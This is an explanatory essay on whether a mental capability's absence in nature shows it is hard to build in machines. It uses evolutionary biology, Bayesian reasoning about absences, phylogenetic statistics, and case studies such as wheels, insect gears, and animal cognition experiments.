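# What the absence of a mental capability in nature says about how hard it is to build in a machine

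## What would it mean for nature to show that a mind is hard to build?

An argument from absence in nature concludes that a capability is hard to build because animals have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years and no species, or only one, has ever had it. Some people extend this conclusion to artificial minds. A capability is something a mind can do, regardless of the mechanism, so finding the way home is the same capability in a pigeon and in a drone.

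Much of the argument's appeal comes from the quality of what evolution has produced. Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, recalled that the close fit between organisms and their surroundings was once the chief evidence for a divine designer, and that Darwin's theory had to explain this apparent perfection as well as the variety of life. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, judged the human brain far more complex and capable than anything engineers had designed. From this they built a test, the evolutionary optimality challenge, for drugs and other interventions meant to improve healthy people: if the change would be an enhancement, why have people not already evolved to be that way? A proposal can pass if somebody gives a good reason why the improvement never evolved. People who argue from absence treat this question as already settled.

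### Natural selection and its landscape

Individuals of a species differ, and their offspring inherit some of the differences. When an inherited difference leads individuals to leave more offspring, it becomes more common over the generations. Biologists call this process natural selection. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) describes an experiment in which biologists took a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* adapted to 37 °C and grew 115 separate populations of it at 42.2 °C. After 2,000 generations, every population survived the heat better than the ancestral strain and produced more progeny. The mutations behind the change arose at random, and the heat affected only which of them spread.

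Fitness is the number of surviving offspring that an individual can expect to leave over its lifetime. Selection pressure is how much a trait would raise survival and reproduction in a given environment. Heat tolerance, for example, was under strong pressure at 42.2 °C and under much less at 37 °C. Neither quantity depends on future benefits, so a mutation does not spread because it would be useful in a million years, once some further mutation has completed it. *The Danaid Theory of Aging* states that genomes change by small modifications and that every intermediate form has to be viable in its own environment. A lineage's history can therefore prevent it from evolving some traits. No mammal, for example, can regenerate as a starfish does. *Paleomimetics* points out that, unlike an engineering project, an animal's body plan does not begin with an intention.

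Biologists often picture this process as a climb on a fitness landscape. All possible designs are laid out on a plain, with neighbours differing by one small change, and the height of the ground at each point stands for fitness. Natural selection moves a population uphill. In a London Review of Books review of Richard Dawkins's *Climbing Mount Improbable*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor compared this kind of climb to a guessing game. A player takes a random step, continues from there if told "warmer", and goes back if told "colder". The player reaches the goal unless stopped by a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a better design exists further away.

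Evolution can get stuck at local optima even in the laboratory. Orgogozo describes experiments in which biologists evolved an enzyme that protects bacteria against antibiotics. Most lines reach high resistance through the same three mutations, in a fixed order. A few lines first acquire other mutations that stop those three from helping, and they end up with lower resistance. The vertebrate eye may be a much larger-scale example. Its nerve fibres run across the retina and leave a blind spot, which the octopus and its relatives avoid because their retina is the other way round. No vertebrate has evolved that arrangement, and the brain compensates for the gap. Orgogozo says it is unknown whether evolution can reach the highest fitness peaks from every starting point.

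### How engineers train a neural network

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and sends on a signal that depends on the total. The network's behavior therefore depends on its weights. Engineers usually start with random weights, feed in an example, and measure the error, which is how far the output is from the one they want. Backpropagation, which *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) describes as a cornerstone of machine learning, then uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The cycle repeats over a very large number of examples.

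Training resembles evolution in that both proceed by small steps and can stall where no small step helps. But mutations arise whether or not they help, and selection then sorts them through the survival and reproduction of whole individuals. Backpropagation finds a helpful direction for all the weights at once, before any of them changes. A half-trained network that does nothing useful wastes only some electricity, whereas an animal that can do nothing useful leaves no descendants. Engineers also choose the measure of success, and they can scrap a design and start again. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, add that human designers can start from a goal and work backwards to the steps that lead there. They also warn against relying too readily on this advantage, since evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers with advanced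 technology cannot.

### What is missing, and from where

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, mapped known minds in what biologists call morphospaces. One map covers systems without neurons, from single cells to slime moulds and small robots made of living tissue, and its axes are spatial, computational and developmental complexity. Known systems cluster in a few places, with large empty regions between them. In general, Solé and colleagues suggest, an empty region may hold designs that evolution cannot reach, that physics or chemistry restricts, or that would be unstable. On this map, however, they interpret the large gaps as designs that neither evolution nor engineers have yet produced. The size of a gap means little by itself, because the map shows only relative positions, not true distances.

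Absences also differ in how much of life they cover. The direct copying of learned knowledge from one brain to another seems to be missing from all life. A young animal can watch its mother open a nut, but it still has to learn the skill with its own brain, and what the mother knew and never showed is lost when she dies. (Engineers copy a trained network as they would any other file.)

Only the human lineage has open-ended language. Solé and Seoane grant that other species have complex communication systems, but they find recursion only in human language. Recursion allows a phrase to sit inside another phrase of the same kind, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the fish", and they trace the unlimited range of human language to this feature. Even this single case proves that ordinary living matter can support open-ended language. There is no such proof from biology for brain-to-brain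 copying.

The absence of minds far beyond the human is one of degree. Memory, planning and language all exist, but nobody has found an animal with much more of them than people have. Such an absence depends on how these abilities are measured and when. A survey of the Earth ten million years ago would have found no human-level mind either, and it would have been wrong to conclude that minds had reached their limit.

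### Impossible, too costly or hard to find

"Hard to build" is just as vague. It can mean that the laws of physics forbid the capability. *The Danaid Theory of Aging* gives the example of inverting gravity, which no gene does and no engineer will do either. Such an impossibility applies to every builder, so it is the strongest conclusion one could draw from an absence in nature.

The absence of a capability in nature can also mean that its burdens outweigh its benefits. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns, according to Bostrom and colleagues. For ancestors who often went short of food, a larger brain might have been a net disadvantage even if it had made them cleverer. Bostrom and colleagues argue that plentiful food has since eased this burden, and that the caesarean section has eased the limit the birth canal set on the size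 of a baby's head. Burdens of this kind depend on the builder's circumstances. A burden falls on every builder only if it comes from the task itself, for instance if the task requires a certain amount of computation whatever the method.

A capability may also be possible and need few resources, but be hard to find. *The laws of life* (Cockell, 2017) gives a sense of the numbers involved. Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which life mostly uses 20 types, so a chain of 200 has 20 to the power of 200 possible sequences, or about 10 to the power of 260. No search could go through them one by one. Cockell adds that sections of these chains fold into only a small number of shapes, so the count exaggerates the real variety. How hard a design is to find depends as much on the search method as on the design, because one method may have to pass through much worse designs to reach a good one that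 another can reach by gradual improvement.

People speak, so open-ended language is physically possible, and a human body can supply the resources it needs. If it is hard at all, it must be either hard for evolution to find or too demanding for most animals, given how they live. As far as biology shows, minds far above the human level could be physically impossible, too demanding, or hard for evolution to find.

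### Why no large animal has wheels

Biologists have argued for decades over a similar physical absence, the lack of wheels in large animals. The anatomist Michael LaBarbera opened a 1983 article, excerpted in Improbable Research's *Again, Why Don't Animals Have Wheels?* (2013), by calling the missing wheel part of the "professional folklore" of his field. He wrote that teachers use it to illustrate the limits on the forms that natural selection can produce. Rotation itself is possible in living things, since many bacteria swim by spinning a corkscrew-shaped tail with a tiny rotary motor at its base.

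One explanation for a capability's absence is that natural selection could not produce it. Live Science's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?* quotes Dawkins, who suggested that the wheel may lie in plain view and yet on "the other side of a deep valley". Half a wheel does not turn, so the early stages would not have helped an animal. The eye is far more complicated, but every stage of it is useful. A patch of light-sensitive cells shows where the sun is, a patch at the bottom of a pit shows where light comes from, and a pit with a narrow opening forms an image. Orgogozo reports that light-detecting organs evolved independently in at least 49 lineages.

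Growing a wheel would also be a problem, even for an animal with the right genes. A wheel has to turn without limit, so any blood vessels and nerves running into it would twist into knots. This kind of difficulty is a constraint, which *Morphological ant mimics* defines as something that limits or biases the available heritable variation. A trade-off, by contrast, affects what selection favours. The constraint on wheels may not be absolute, because a wheel made of dead material, like hair or nails, would need no blood supply.

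LaBarbera thought wheels would mostly be of little use. Science Musings (1993) summarises his figures for animals that swim or fly: a ship's propeller turns about 60% of its power into thrust and a typical aircraft propeller about 80%, while a flexible fin or wing can reach 96%. On land, a six-inch kerb can stop a wheelchair. Cockell argues from physics that a wheel cannot climb an obstacle higher than its own radius unless something lifts it, and that sand and wet soil hold it back. When the Roman roads of the Middle East and North Africa fell into disrepair, traders gave up carts for camels.

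Cockell concludes that legs evolved because of physics, not historical accident. He notes that on flat, dry plains, where rolling works well, dung beetles push balls of dung and tumbleweeds roll. This supports the view that wheels are of little use elsewhere, but it probably does not settle the matter. Neither the beetle nor the tumbleweed has an axle, and if usefulness were all that mattered, we might expect to find an animal with wheels on those plains. More than one of the explanations may be true.

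These explanations imply quite different things for a wheelwright. The deep valley does not matter to someone who can carve the whole wheel before using it, and neither does the problem of blood vessels. Obstacles and soft ground hinder a cart as much as they would a wheeled animal, and people dealt with them by building roads.

### The two steps of the inference

The argument from absence therefore has two steps. The first goes from the absence of a capability to an evolutionary barrier, which is a reason why natural selection in living things could not reach it. The second goes from that barrier to a design barrier, which is a reason why the capability is impossible or very hard for any builder to produce, whatever the materials or method. Either step can fail on its own. If wheels are missing because they would have been of little use, the first step fails, because their absence doesn't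 show that selection could not have produced them. If Dawkins is right about the valley, the first step holds but the second fails, because people can build carts with wheels.

Evolution could not have made anything that no builder could make, so a design barrier always produces an absence in nature. This is part of the appeal of arguing in the opposite direction, from an absence to a design barrier, but an absence can have other causes. Solé and Seoane ask whether some artificial minds lie beyond the reach of evolution alone, and for any such mind there would be an evolutionary barrier without a design barrier.

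The two steps also require different evidence. Biologists can study the first with fossils, family trees and populations evolving in the laboratory. Evidence for the second comes from physics, the theory of computation and what engineers have managed to build.

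## When does an absence count as evidence of a barrier?

The absence of a capability from nature is evidence of an evolutionary barrier only to the extent that the capability would probably have evolved without one. Eyes have evolved many times, so they are clearly useful and evolution can produce them. If biologists found another sunlit planet with many animals but no eyes, they would suspect that something there had prevented eyes from evolving. The absence of wheels is much less surprising, at least if LaBarbera was right that most animals would have little use for them.

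### Bayes' rule and twenty lineages

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, puts numbers on this. The calculation starts from a prior, which is the probability that someone gives to a barrier before looking at the record. The result is a posterior, the probability they should give to it afterwards. A barrier in the strict sense guarantees that no lineage has the capability. Let b be the prior, and let m be the probability that every lineage would have missed the capability even without a barrier. The rule then reduces to:

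posterior = b / (b + (1 − b) × m)

The evidence affects the posterior only through m. If m is close to 1, the absence was likely even without a barrier, so the posterior stays close to b. If m is close to 0, the posterior is close to 1.

Suppose the prior probability of a barrier is 0.3, and 20 lineages could each have evolved the capability independently. If each had a 10% chance without a barrier, the probability that none would evolve it is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 0.12. The posterior probability of a barrier is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12), or about 0.78. If each lineage instead had only a 0.5% chance, the probability that none would evolve it is about 0.90, and the same absence in all 20 lineages raises the probability of a barrier only to about 0.32.

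With this prior and 20 lineages, the probability of a barrier exceeds 0.5 only if each lineage had more than about a 4% chance of evolving the capability without one. A rough guide to the strength of the evidence is the number of appearances expected without a barrier, which is 2 in the 10% case and 0.1 in the 0.5% case. Many lineages can make up for a low chance in each. With 1,000 independent lineages and a 0.5% chance in each, the expected number is 5, and finding none would raise the probability of a barrier to 0.98.

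People rarely know the chance that a lineage would evolve the capability if there were no barrier, and it is a mistake to replace the possible values with their average. Suppose someone thinks 10% and 0.5% are equally likely to be the right figure. Using the average of 5.25% for every lineage gives a posterior probability of 0.56 that there is a barrier. The correct method averages the two probabilities that all 20 lineages miss, 0.12 and 0.90, and gives 0.46. The results differ because the absence is also evidence about the chance itself. If there is no barrier, 20 misses make it about 88% likely that the lower figure is the right one.

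The prior matters too, and 0.3 is only an illustration. *Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution* gives some reason to start lower. *Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution* is a review of 32 states that seem closed to major groups of organisms with complex cells, or to the inhabitants of water, land or air. Its conclusion is that no such constraint is absolute and that most reflect the limited time and energy of individual organisms. Somebody who accepts this might give a strict barrier a prior of 0.05. The 20 lineages with a 10% chance each would then raise it only to 0.30. (All these figures also assume that the capability really is absent and that observers have not overlooked it.)

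Not everyone accepts that probability is the right way to think about absences. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, criticises the view that a failure to find something counts as evidence only when people strongly expected to find it. Scientists who study the deep past often argue from absences but seldom have such strong expectations. Brewer argues that their arguments are justified instead because they give researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Bayes' rule does not require a strong expectation, since even the 0.5% case moves the probability from 0.30 to 0.32. But a shift that small justifies very little, and Brewer may be right that such an absence is mainly useful for prompting people to look for its cause.

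### What twenty failures rule out

Doctors face a similar problem when a complication has never happened. Under the rule of three, if none of n patients has had the complication, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/n. The statistician Hanley published the rule in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient had died in their series of operations.

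If the true rate of a complication is p, the probability that n patients in a row avoid it is (1 − p) to the power of n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time. For large n, that rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series had reported a blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

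For 20 lineages without a capability, the rule gives an upper limit of 15%, and the exact calculation gives 14%. The two figures that led to such different posteriors, 10% and 0.5%, both lie below that limit, so the record cannot be used to choose between them. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 independent lineages, and no number of failures would lower it to zero, the figure a strict barrier implies. An argument from absence therefore needs a reason from outside the record to think the capability was likely to appear.

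To say there is a barrier is also to claim that natural selection could never reach something, but the record covers only what it has reached so far. Day (2011), in *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit*, proved that it is hard even in principle to determine what evolution will never reach. The proof concerns a very simple population whose DNA can grow to any length, so it may keep evolving into new states forever. Day assumed that biologists know exactly how each generation gives rise to the next, and asked whether any theory could then sort all possible states into those that evolution will eventually reach and those it never will.

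Such a theory is possible if and only if evolution is progressive. Day calls evolution progressive if someone could number its states so that it always moves to a higher number. Then, if evolution skips a number, the state with that number will never occur. Without such a numbering, no general method can tell states that have not occurred yet from states that never will. The theorem still allows biologists to settle particular cases, such as a gene that inverts gravity, which physics rules out.

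### Why species are not separate trials

Twenty is a larger number than it seems beside the millions of species that lack open-ended language, because related species inherit most of their traits from common ancestors and so are not independent trials. Every vertebrate has a blind spot because an early ancestor had one. Anyone who counted vertebrates species by species would conclude that evolution had failed tens of thousands of times to produce an eye without a blind spot, like the octopus's, when the whole group may reflect a single early event.

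The best-known warning about this comes from a 1985 article by the biologist Felsenstein. He imagined two groups of species that had separated long ago, and let two traits evolve randomly and independently. Species within each group resembled one another, so the data formed two clusters, and an ordinary regression found a significant relationship between the traits. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell revisited this example in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods* (2018) and simulated a single abrupt change at the base of one group. The larger the change, the more often they found a significant relationship, even with the methods biologists use to correct for shared ancestry.

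The same mistake is easy to make when explaining an absence. If all the species that lack a capability inherited both that lack and some feature of the brain from one ancestor, they count as one observation, however many species there are. Someone who counts each species separately may conclude too readily that the feature prevents the capability.

Relatedness can greatly reduce the count. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, calculated the reduction for biologists who want to estimate a trait of a group's common ancestor from its living descendants. For this purpose, a set of 49 mammal species carries as much information as about 6 independent ones, and a set of 25 plant species as much as about 5.5. Adding species cannot raise this effective number above kT/t, where k is the number of branches that leave the root of the family tree, t is the length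 of the shortest of them, and T is the distance from the root to the present. If the tree starts with two branches that each last for half its depth, no number of species can carry more information than four independent ones.

Those figures apply to traits that drift gradually, such as flower size, so they do not transfer directly to a capability that a species either has or lacks. For such either-or traits, *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2015) repeats an older point that the effective number of species cannot exceed the number of independent evolutionary changes. There are no such changes to count for a capability that has never appeared.

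One can instead count how much time evolution had to produce the capability. Ané mentions a measure by Paradis and Claude that adds up the lengths of all the branches in a family tree and divides the sum by the distance from the root to the present. For example, suppose two species shared 90 million years of history and then evolved separately for 10 million. The shared history counts only once, so together they have had 110 million years of evolution. Dividing by the 100 million years from the root to the present gives 1.1 lineages. This seems the natural measure for an absence if the capability was equally likely to arise in any million years on any branch.

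The correction can be large. If 20 lineages, each with a 10% chance of evolving the capability, are equivalent to only 5 independent ones, the probability that none evolves it rises from 0.12 to 0.59, and the posterior probability of a barrier falls from 0.78 to 0.42.

### Why have we not already evolved to be that way?

Nobody can look up the chance that a lineage would have evolved a capability it lacks. The evolutionary optimality challenge, the question of why a supposed improvement has not already evolved, is a way to reason about that chance without numbers. Bostrom and colleagues, who based their chapter closely on an earlier one by Bostrom and Sandberg, sort the good answers into altered trade-offs, evolutionary incapacity and value discordance.

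An answer that appeals to altered trade-offs is that the change would not have been an improvement in the conditions in which people evolved. One of their examples is attention. Hunter-gatherers had to stay aware of their surroundings to notice predators and enemies, and had little use for concentrating on a page of text for hours. Office workers need to concentrate and have little need to watch for danger. A drug that shifts the balance towards concentration might therefore help them, although the same shift could have killed their ancestors.

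Value discordance means that people want something that does not increase the number of their surviving offspring. Contraceptives are an obvious case. Many people would like to switch their fertility off at will, but natural selection has, unsurprisingly, not produced such a switch.

Evolutionary incapacity covers traits that would have increased fitness but did not evolve. Bostrom and colleagues divide it further:

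- Fundamental inability: no organism is likely to be able to make diamond, so it is unsurprising that people do not have diamond tooth enamel.
- Local optima: the appendix can become fatally infected, and our ancestors might have been better off without it. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection may have been unable to shrink it away step by step.
- Lags: most people lose the ability to digest milk sugar after infancy. Dairy farming has favoured adults who keep it for only 5,000 to 10,000 years, and about 35% of the world's adults now have it.

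Lags can be very long. Bostrom and colleagues cite a calculation that a mutation raising fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 members of a population to half of them. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years.

Altered trade-offs and value discordance make a capability unlikely to evolve even without a barrier, so its absence barely changes the probability that a barrier exists. Fundamental inability and local optima are evolutionary barriers. A lag disappears with time, though it can look like a barrier if we observe evolution at only one moment.

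Bostrom and colleagues warn that a fundamental inability has to cover every means to the same end. When a capability is defined by its result, showing that evolution could not have used the engineer's particular means is not enough. Organisms cannot make diamond, but the benefit of diamond enamel is teeth that last, and sharks get that by growing new ones. Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of silicon chips, which evolution could probably never have produced. That does not explain why people are so slow at arithmetic, because neurons might have done it faster with different wiring.

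The next step depends on how well someone can answer the challenge. If they have no idea why the trait did not evolve, Bostrom and colleagues recommend great caution, unless there is other evidence that the change is safe. If the best explanation suggests that the trait would be harmful even now, they expect the intervention to fail or backfire. If several plausible explanations disagree, each should be weighed by its probability. A convincing explanation of why a beneficial trait would not have evolved removes the special reason for pessimism, though the intervention may still fail for ordinary reasons.

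Powell and Buchanan objected that the approach depends on a false belief that evolved organisms are nearly perfect. Bostrom and colleagues replied that the challenge is a search for ways evolution falls short, and that overestimating evolution would only produce false alarms. This seems a fair defence for a test of new medicines, where a false alarm leads to some unnecessary caution. The same overestimate matters more in the argument from absence, because someone who believes that evolution finds most useful things will assume a high chance per lineage, and may arrive at 0.78 when the right answer is 0.32.

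### From better people to artificial minds

Both versions of the challenge concern human enhancement. Some of the reasoning does not apply to building an artificial mind, because the engineer has a different starting point.

The argument from altered trade-offs applies well to machines. A computer does not have to pass through a birth canal or live on what a forager can gather, so the trade-offs change far more for a machine than for a modern human. But the argument is less reassuring for people building a mind than for people enhancing a brain, who start with one that works. Bostrom and colleagues compare enhancement to fitting a car with new tyres for icy roads, which takes much less skill than designing a car. Building a mind is like designing the whole car, and knowing that evolution worked under tighter limits does not tell the builders how to do it.

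Evolution's fundamental inability to build something may be the best reason to discount its absence in nature, since computers already consist of materials that no organism can assemble. Bostrom and colleagues note that some features are practically impossible to build without a certain tool, however clever the engineer, but easy with it. Evolutionary lag also limits engineers much less, because a useful change to a program does not need thousands of generations to spread. Local optima are only partly a reason to discount an absence, since engineers can plan ahead but the training of a network can also stall.

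Value discordance applies to machines as much as to people, but it supports only a weak conclusion. If a capability never helped any animal leave more offspring, its absence is not evidence that it is either hard or easy to build.

The challenge is least useful for machines when nobody can answer it. In medicine, an unexplained absence suggests a hidden drawback. Bostrom and colleagues mention mice that scientists genetically engineered to have better memories, which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. A doctor would want to know about this side effect before giving people a memory drug. But it is no reason to expect trouble from a larger memory in a computer, because the side effect may come from the way a mouse's brain works. Bostrom and colleagues also expect the challenge to weaken with time, since it becomes more reasonable to think that people can outdo evolution as technology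 advances.

### From an evolutionary barrier to a design barrier

A convincing case that evolution faced a barrier does not settle whether engineers would face it too. Every design barrier is also an evolutionary barrier, so the probability of a design barrier is the probability of an evolutionary barrier multiplied by the probability that such a barrier would also stop every other builder.

Suppose that this second probability is 0.2. Before anyone looks at the record, an evolutionary barrier has a probability of 0.3 and a design barrier 0.06. If 20 lineages with a 10% chance each have all missed the capability, the figures rise to 0.78 and 0.16. If the chance was only 0.5%, they are 0.32 and 0.06. Other assumptions give the following results:

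| Probability that an evolutionary barrier is also a design barrier | Design barrier after 20 misses, 10% chance each | Design barrier after 20 misses, 0.5% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The absence does not change the figure in the left-hand column, because life would lack the capability whether the barrier stopped only natural selection or engineers as well. If that figure is 0.2, no number of absences can raise the probability of a design barrier above 0.2. Someone who looks at the 20 lineages and gives a design barrier a probability of 0.78 has assumed that any barrier to evolution is also a barrier to engineers.

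A better estimate of the probability that a barrier in nature also stops engineers has to come from the reason for the barrier. Organisms cannot make diamond, but factories can, so that barrier does not stop engineers. The probability is also low when the barrier is a fitness valley that a planner can avoid. It should be high only when the obstacle lies in the task itself.

Engineers' efforts also provide evidence. In the case where a design barrier has a probability of 0.16, suppose that five serious projects try to build the capability, each with a 30% chance of success if there is no design barrier. If all five fail, the probability of a design barrier rises to 0.52. This figure assumes that the projects are independent, but engineers who have read the same textbooks are no more independent than related species are. If one project succeeds at a reasonable cost, the probability of a design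 barrier falls to zero, while the probability of an evolutionary barrier falls only from 0.78 to 0.74.

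## Is the capability absent, or has it been missed?

An argument from absence fails if some animal has the capability and nobody has noticed. Until 2013, people generally thought that only engineers made interlocking gears. Burrows and Sutton (2013), in *Interacting Gears Synchronize Propulsive Leg Movements in a Jumping Insect*, described working gears in the young of *Issus coleoptratus*, a planthopper common in European gardens.

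The insect jumps by pushing with both hind legs, and would spin if one pushed slightly before the other. High-speed video showed the legs starting within 30 millionths of a second of each other. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so nerves alone could hardly keep the legs so closely in time. The top of each hind leg has a curved strip of 10 to 12 teeth, and the two strips mesh. When Burrows and Sutton moved the tendon of one leg's jumping muscle, the other leg moved as well, even in a dead insect. (There is one tooth for every 8.5 degrees of rotation, so a strip covers only about a quarter of a circle. Large animals still have no wheels.)

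*This Insect Has Gears In Its Legs* (Yong, 2013) reports that scientists noted the gear teeth in the 1950s but did not know what they were for. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Sutton said that people associate gears with human machinery only because "we didn't look hard enough". That seems a little unfair to the earlier scientists, who had looked at the legs, but not while they were moving.

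Oversights like this weaken the evidence for a barrier. If each of 20 lineages would have a 10% chance of having the capability without a barrier, finding it in none of them raises the probability of a barrier from 0.3 to 0.78 only if observers would have noticed it in any lineage that had it. If they would notice it only half the time, the probability of finding nothing without a barrier rises from 0.12 to 0.36, and the probability of a barrier falls to 0.54. If they would notice it one time in ten, the probability of a barrier is 0.34, barely above the initial 0.3.

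### Ten animals that fail a test

Mental capabilities usually show only in behaviour, so they are easier to miss than physical structures such as gears. Researchers have to set a task to test for a capability, and an animal can fail the task for reasons that have little to do with its abilities.

Suppose that one animal in five can do the task, and researchers test ten. The probability that all ten fail is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 0.11. The researchers would need to test 14 animals to bring it below 0.05. Now suppose that even a capable animal performs only half the time, because it is sometimes frightened, full or bored. The probability that all ten fail rises to about 0.35, and the researchers would need 29 animals to bring it below 0.05. Testing the same animals again helps only if their reasons for failing change from one day to the next.

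Many experiments are smaller than this. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make...*, a study of sharp stone tools, tested four chimpanzees under six conditions. Its title is a general statement about chimpanzees of this kind, but if one in five of them could learn the skill, four chosen at random would still all fail 41% of the time.

Titles of animal cognition papers commonly state that there was no effect when the study only failed to detect one. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* (Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues, 2023) examined 283 articles on animal cognition, behaviour and welfare that made claims from non-significant results. A result is usually called non-significant if data at least as extreme would turn up more than 5% of the time when there was no effect, and a small study can easily produce such a result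 even when the effect is real. Of the 44 titles that contained a claim of this kind, 37 stated that there was no effect. The pattern of results across the articles was also consistent with low statistical power, meaning that the studies had a small chance of detecting the effects they were looking for. Farrar and colleagues allow that some of these claims may be loosely worded, since a scientist may write "no difference" and mean "no significant difference". But anyone who compiles a list of missing capabilities from titles and abstracts will have trouble telling which was meant.

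An animal may also fail to show a capability because it lacks motivation. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment in which researchers gave wild chimpanzees nuts and everything they needed to crack them. Roughly 20 animals made about 100 visits over more than a year, and none learned to crack a nut. They may not have wanted the nuts. Other studies report that captive chimpanzees with no relevant experience invented nut cracking, so one community's failure doesn't show that the species lacks the ability.

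A task can also be harder than it looks. One well-known test involves bending a straight wire into a hook and using it to lift a basket out of a tube. According to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, children up to the age of five fail it, and most do not succeed until they are eight. A researcher who tested only five-year-olds might wrongly conclude that people cannot make hooks.

### Learning what nobody invented alone

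No one starting from scratch could work out how to split the atom in a single lifetime. People can do it because each generation learns from the last and adds something, which researchers call cumulative culture. Two experiments published in March 2024 challenged the view, held by some researchers, that only humans can learn from others a skill too complex to invent alone.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab to reach sugar water. The first push brought no reward. Three colonies spent 36 or 72 hours with closed boxes and no trained bee, and no bee opened one. The experimenters also found it difficult to train a bee, and succeeded only after they put a temporary reward under the blue tab. They then paired 15 untrained bees with trained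 demonstrators, and five learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first push.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all, a kind of vending machine. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it shut. None managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill.

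Both findings rest on the failure of untrained animals to invent the skill, but these null results are better than most. Thirteen bees in two earlier colonies had learned to open a simpler, one-step box without a demonstrator, so bees do work at such boxes. In each group, the chimpanzees were keen enough to break the lid off the machine and eat the peanuts inside. Still, by the rule of three, up to about 4.5% of such chimpanzees might invent the skill in three months, and the limit is higher if members of a group are not independent. Even a far lower rate could start a tradition in a large wild population. Bridges and colleagues concede that one bee in a million might solve their box.

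*Social learning and culture in bees* (Nityananda, 2024) argues that the bees did not show cumulative culture. The experimenters supplied the innovation, and no bee improved on it. Observers that stayed close to a demonstrator presumably got some of the sugar, so they may have learned by ordinary association with a reward. The details fit this explanation quite well. All five successful bees had followed demonstrators that combined the two pushes into one squeezing movement, and none of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned the task.

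This is a good objection to calling the result culture. It matters less if the capability is defined by its result, because the bees did learn from others something that no bee is known to have worked out alone. If simple association is enough, that suggests an engineer could build the capability with less machinery than people had assumed.

Whether cumulative culture is absent in other animals depends on how it is defined. Thornton and Mesoudi, in *Untenable propositions and alternative avenues*, reject the claim that it is unique to humans. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* sets out four criteria: interaction between individuals introduces variation, social learning passes the behaviour on, performance improves, and the process repeats over generations. Few animal examples meet all four. Homing pigeons have been credited with doing so, in experiments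 where their routes improved as experienced birds were replaced with new ones. Stricter criteria, such as requiring that separate traditions be recombined, rule out nearly every animal case.

### Do bonobos combine calls as people combine words?

In human language, the meaning of a phrase depends on its words and how they are combined, a property called compositionality. In the simplest cases, the meanings just add up. In others, one word modifies another. A "bad dancer", for example, is someone who dances badly, not necessarily a bad person. Linguists call this second kind nontrivial, and recent studies had suggested that animals lack it.

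Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, reported three nontrivial call combinations in wild bonobos. According to Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, Berthet spent five months recording 700 calls and noting some 300 details of the circumstances of each, such as whether the caller was feeding or another group was nearby. The researchers used these details to map the calls, placing those made in similar circumstances close together. They counted a combination as nontrivial if its position on the map suggested a meaning beyond the sum of its two parts.

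Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, ran the same analysis on 10,000 datasets in which the circumstances were random. A sound test would find a pattern in about 5% of them. This analysis found at least one pattern in 34.5%, and in 84.3% when the simulations kept the gaps in the original data. Suppose we start with a 0.50 probability that bonobos have the capability, and the method never misses a real case. A positive result then raises that probability to 0.74 if the false-positive rate is 34.5%, but only to 0.54 if it is 84.3%. This calculation may slightly understate the evidence, since Berthet and colleagues reported three combinations and the simulations counted any dataset with at least one significant comparison.

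Wartel and colleagues also shuffled the labels on the real calls. In about 26% of the shuffled datasets, the types of call were at least as distinct as in the original. They concluded that the study contains no statistically significant evidence of compositionality. But this is a null result too. Their test covered single calls as well as combinations, so if it proved that compositionality is absent, it would also prove that bonobos' peeps and whistles are unrelated to circumstances. It seems at least as likely that the data were too sparse, since some combinations appeared only five times.

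A more direct test would use combinations that the animal has never heard. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, points out that people understand "bad mopper" the first time they hear it, so they cannot have memorised its meaning. Researchers tried something similar with Japanese great tits, which join an alert call to a call that summons other birds, and then mob a predator. When the second call was replaced with the willow tit's equivalent, the birds responded much as before. Klinedinst is not fully convinced that they were applying a rule. European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of a related species that lives nowhere near them, so the Japanese birds may also have just recognised the sound.

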